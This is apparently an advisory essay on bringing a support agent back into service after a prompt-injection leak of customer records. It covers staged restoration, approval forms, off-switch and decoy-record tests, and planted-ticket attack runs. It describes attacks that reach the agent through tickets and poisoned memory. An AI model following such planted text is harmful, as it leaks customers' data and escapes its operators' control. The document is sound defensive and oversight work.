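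NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that recovery from an AI incident can range from restoring a backup to retraining a model. But for checking a restored AI system before it returns to normal service, it says only that "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." It gives more specific advice only for AI systems used in cyber defence, where staff should look for leftover poisoning and measure accuracy and false alarms. Those checks would suit a support agent just as well.

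The draft received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later version. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use instead of AI.

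Newer US guidance deals directly with restarting agents, though mainly agents in training or evaluation. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under these practices, operators should first check that their monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

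However, these practices concern agents that act without instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so their main definition doesn't cover the support agent's leak. The company can still use the restart checks, because an off switch has to work whatever made the agent misbehave.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update Nelson and colleagues' recommendations for AI and to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

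The Coalition for Secure AI's framework comes closest to describing what the company needs. It calls for following a repair with penetration tests, attempts to reproduce the attack, and exercises in which testers play the attacker. It then recommends restoring service in phases, with verification criteria, closer monitoring and leadership approval at key stages.

The recovery advice in these documents sets no numerical threshold for restoring an agent. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions performance and fairness thresholds for returning to full service without giving figures. The anomaly score of 0.85 in one of its sample playbooks is for flagging suspicious training data. No single threshold would suit every agent, since the number of clean runs needed can range from dozens to tens of thousands. But without any number, a company could follow the advice and restore an agent after one clean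 replay.

### A playbook that stops too early

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection bases the response on where the planted text arrived. If a user typed it, responders suspend the session. If it was in a retrieved document, they filter or remove the document. If it was in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline and start a security review. In all three cases, they then alert the security team and log the incident. The playbook ends there, without a step for switching a disabled agent back on.

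The March attack arrived in a ticket, so this playbook would remove the ticket and leave the agent running. A separate playbook covers poisoned memory, but it also ends after responders clean the memory and log the incident, with no step for returning the agent to service. The framework's example table of roles makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, with an engineer doing the work and lawyers advising, but it has no row for bringing the model back.

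Before an incident, the company should name the people who may approve the agent's return to service, list the evidence they need and say which permissions each approval covers. Bartock and colleagues recommend naming at least two managers with authority to start a recovery plan. If the company also named two people for each approval, one person's holiday would not delay the decision.

### Who is responsible for what?

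The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, the servers that run it and standard safeguards. It makes the organisations that use the model responsible for its prompts and context, the filtering in their own applications, compliance and incident detection. Within the help desk company, the system owner is the manager who relies on the agent, the head of customer service.

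| Party | Responsible for | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its built-in filters and the servers that run it | When to release a fix |
| Deployer (the company) | The data and tools it connects, its contracts, and telling affected customers | How much risk to accept |
| System owner | Defining the agent's job, checking its replies and measuring the cost of downtime | Whether the agent is useful enough to return |
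| Security team | The clean-up, attack tests, permission limits and monitoring | Whether the evidence meets the agreed conditions |

The system owner and the head of security should both have to approve a return, but either should be able to switch the agent off without the other's approval. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts some work, while a mistaken return could leak customer records. The two managers also have different incentives. The system owner, such as a head of customer service, sees the backlog grow every day, while the head of security will probably get the blame for a second leak. If they disagree, a senior manager can decide and record the reason.

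Whoever carried out the repair should explain it to the testers but shouldn't decide whether it passed.

### What to ask the provider

The company can't inspect a change to a rented model, but it can ask the provider for information about it:

- which part changed (the model, a filter or a tool), and when the change reached the company's account
- what kinds of attack the provider tried, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, and whether testers could revise their attacks
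- how to identify the exact model version in the company's logs
- how much notice the provider will give of the next change, and whether the company can stay on the old version while it tests the new one
- the provider's own records of the agent's network connections during the incident

The last item matters because some traffic leaves from the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, and never appears in the customer's logs.

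A provider may reasonably withhold details that would help attackers, but it could still report how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded. A small customer may not get even those numbers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends contracts that define each party's role in an incident, and a customer will have more bargaining power before it signs one.

If the provider doesn't answer, the company should treat the fix as unverified. It shouldn't give the agent more authority just because the provider says the problem is solved.

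### Four stages of return

The agent can return in four stages. The durations and amounts below are invented.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Conditions for entry | Monitoring | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Handle invented tickets with substitute tools | Clean stores, new credentials and working logs | Staff read every transcript in which an attack succeeded or a safeguard blocked it | Until all tests are complete |
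| Live inputs without actions | Read real tickets, while software records its replies and tool requests without carrying them out | The agent has passed the attack tests, and its limits and off switch work | Staff compare its drafts with the replies people send, and review every forbidden request | Two weeks |
| Limited users and tools | Send routine replies to 5% of customers and pay refunds of up to £20, with a £40 daily total | Useful drafts, an explanation for every forbidden request, and a signed approval | A person reads every reply for the first week and a sample after that | Four weeks |
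| Full service | Serve all customers under the permission plan | An explanation for every forbidden request in the limited stage, and a new approval | Sampled replies, alerts and nightly test attacks | Until the approval expires |

"Full service" here means everything the permission plan allows, not the permissions the agent had in March.

In the second stage, saving a note counts as an action. If the agent could write to its real memory while reading live tickets, an attacker could plant a note that could affect the agent once it regains its tools. The software should keep these notes in a temporary store, and staff should discard or check them before the next stage.

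Two weeks of live tickets without an incident are weak evidence that the agent can resist an attack. At 1,000 tickets a day, it would read about 10,000 in ten working days, but if a real attack arrives once every ten days, only one or two of those tickets would be hostile. This stage is better for checking whether the agent is useful, whether its filters raise too many false alarms and whether the monitoring works. To test the agent's resistance, staff can plant their own simulated attacks in the queue.

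In the third stage, the company should assign the agent a random sample of accounts instead of a random sample of tickets. If each ticket had a 5% chance of reaching the agent, an attacker who filed ten would have a 40% chance of reaching it at least once. If the agent serves 5% of accounts, an attacker with one account has a 5% chance however many tickets they file. Attackers can open more accounts, so the company might include only customers who have already bought something.

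The small group also makes human checks affordable, since a person would have only about 50 replies a day to read.

Before the second stage, staff should test the off switch while the agent is halfway through a task. The agent should stop, and no pending email or refund should go out. Staff should also have a plan for answering tickets without the agent, or they may hesitate to use the switch when the help desk is busy.

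### When to switch off or test again

Some events should stop the agent immediately, while others only require the company to delay a change until staff have tested it.

| Event | Immediate response | What to do before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes a forbidden action | Switch it off | Find the cause and start again from the isolated test |
| Logging, monitoring or a permission limit fails | Switch it off | Repair the failed part and test it directly |
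| The agent opens a decoy customer record | Switch it off | Find out what led it there |
| Software blocks a forbidden request that staff can't explain | Stop live actions | Trace the source, then test similar attacks |
| The provider changes the model or its filters | Stop live actions | Repeat the attack tests and ordinary tasks |
| Someone wants to add a tool or widen a permission | Keep the addition off | Test every route to a forbidden action, and attacks that use the addition |
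| Someone wants to connect a new kind of input | Keep it disconnected | Test attacks through that input |
| An approval expires | Return to the last approved stage | Repeat any tests whose results have also expired |

A decoy customer record is a fake record that no genuine ticket should lead the agent to open. The October practices suggest placing similar decoys, called canaries, to detect agents that have gained more access than intended.

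The provider may change the model without telling the company. To catch this, staff can run the same 100 planted tickets every night on an isolated copy of the agent. If a change raised the average attack success rate from zero to 5%, and the runs were independent, there would be a 99% chance of at least one attack succeeding on the first night. If the rate rose to only 1%, the chance would be 63%. These tests are useful, but they don't replace testing with new attacks.

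If researchers publish a new attack on the same product, staff should try it on the isolated copy without waiting for a successful attack on their own agent. They can skip the full set of tests for a change that can't affect the agent's behaviour, such as a new colour on the approval screen. But even a one-line change to the standing instructions needs the full set, because it can affect how the agent handles every ticket.

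### A completed sign-off

The invented form below records the decision to move the support agent to limited service on 27 April, about six weeks after the company switched it off. In the previous stage, the agent received live inputs but took no actions. The approval covers only routine replies and small refunds for 5% of customers.

| Condition | Evidence | Result | Approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
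| The agent's stores contain no known injected content | Full database listings and a trace from the original ticket | Met. Staff deleted 41 notes and rebuilt the index | Head of security | If old text reappears |
| Old credentials no longer work | Login attempts with all six | Met. Every attempt failed | Head of security | None |
| Permission limits hold | 31 direct requests | Met. The software gave the expected result each time | Head of security | 27 July, or any change to tools or permissions |
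| Planted tickets rarely cause improper refunds | 300 different tickets, one run each, after the final repair | Met. No improper refunds, 95% upper limit 1.0% | Head of security | 27 July, or any model or filter change |
| Adaptive testers can't obtain an improper refund | Five working days of attacks by staff who didn't work on the repair | Met on the second attempt. The first set of tests found a successful attack on day two | Head of security | 27 July, or any model or filter change |
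| The agent can do its job | Reviewers rated replies to 200 old tickets without knowing which version wrote them | Met. 185 acceptable replies, compared with 188 before the repair | Head of customer service | 27 July, or any change to the model or instructions |
| Live tickets cause no unexplained forbidden requests | Ten working days, including 20 planted tickets | Met. One planted ticket caused a forbidden email request, and the mail rule refused it | Both heads | 25 May |
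| Monitoring and the off switch work | Three shutdowns during tasks | Met. The agent stopped each time, and no queued action went out | Head of security | 25 May |
| The provider has explained its fix | Written answers | **Not met.** It confirmed a new filter but gave no test results | Operations director accepts the exception | 25 May |
| The company has told the affected customers | Copies of the letters and legal advice | Met | Legal adviser | None |
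| **Decision: begin limited service** | All of the above | **Approved with one exception** | Both heads and the operations director | 25 May |

The operations director can reasonably accept the exception because the agent can't email customer records at this stage and can lose at most £40 a day in refunds. The exception would be harder to justify if the agent could send records without a person's approval.

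The form should include failed tests, such as the successful attack on day two. That attack led to another repair, so the company had to restart the adaptive testing and run the 300 tickets on the final version.

The agent should lose its access automatically when its approval expires. The company can issue it credentials that stop working on 25 May, so it can't send replies or pay refunds after that unless the managers renew their approval. A calendar reminder is less reliable, especially if the agent has caused no trouble and everyone is busy.

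### Two restorations after other kinds of incident

Companies have restored access in stages after incidents that didn't involve prompt injection. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI describes returning limited access to an internal agent that it had paused. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's products, then reconnected all of them except Drift.

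Salesforce's decision shows the value of separating the parts of a service, because customers could use Salesloft's other products again without waiting for Drift. The help desk company can similarly let its agent draft replies while the agent's access to customer records remains off. But the company can't remove its model's tendency to follow planted text the way it could revoke a stolen token.

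OpenAI's case is closer in one way because it concerns an agent's behaviour. But OpenAI trains its own models, so it could change the model as well as the agent's permissions. The help desk company rents its model and has to rely more on permissions. Neither case was a test of whether a staged return prevents a second prompt injection.

### The cost of staying offline

Each extra week of testing costs the company the staff time the agent would have saved. Suppose the agent saves staff five minutes on each of 1,000 tickets a day, and an hour of staff time costs £15. Keeping it off then costs about £1,250 a day, or £6,250 for a five-day week. If a leak would cost £500,000, another week of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a leak by at least 1.25 percentage points.

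Restoring the safest tasks early makes it cheaper to test the dangerous ones properly. If drafting replies provides 60% of the savings, the company can recover £750 a day while a person sends the emails. Another week without the remaining permissions then costs £2,500, and the testing pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a leak by half a percentage point.

These figures leave out harms that are hard to price. Customers may wait longer for replacements while the agent is off, and overworked staff may paste tickets into chatbots that the company hasn't approved. But a second leak of the same customers' records could damage their trust much more than the first. Managers should write down their estimates before they see the final test results, because they could easily adjust an uncertain figure to support the decision they already want.

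### Lighter rules for low-risk agents

The full process would be excessive for an agent that has no memory, customer data or outside connections, and that reads approved help pages and suggests wording to an employee. After an incident, staff could reinstall the agent's settings, confirm that nothing else has changed and test it with 59 varied attacks, the number suggested earlier for an agent whose drafts a person reviews. If none succeeds, the system owner could approve the agent's return the same day.

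The company has to judge an agent's risk by everything its output can reach. The program that summarised the support agent's notes in March had no access to refunds or email, but it copied the attacker's address into a summary that two other agents read. If an agent's output goes into another agent's memory or instructions, the company should base the rules for both on the worst action that either could take.

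It should also check the classification whenever someone changes the agent. A drafting tool can become high-risk as soon as an employee connects it to the email server.

### When to retire the agent

Sometimes the company shouldn't restore the agent at all. The case for retiring an agent is strongest when it can't do its job without an unsafe combination of permissions. For example, if the support agent had to send bulk exports of customer records to addresses it found in tickets, the company would do better to use a fixed form and ordinary software.

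Retirement may also make sense if the checks take more time than the agent saves. Suppose a different agent saves staff three minutes on each task but needs a person to spend four minutes reviewing its work. The company would lose a minute on every task even if the agent never leaked anything. An agent that no manager is willing to own should also stay off, because nobody would be responsible for renewing its approvals or responding to its alerts.

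To shut an agent down permanently, staff need to revoke its credentials, delete its scheduled tasks and disconnect it from other agents, because closing the chat window leaves all of these in place. They should store the evidence where no agent can read it, and check the old agent's notes before giving them to a replacement. Otherwise the replacement could start work with the attacker's address already on its list of approved destinations.
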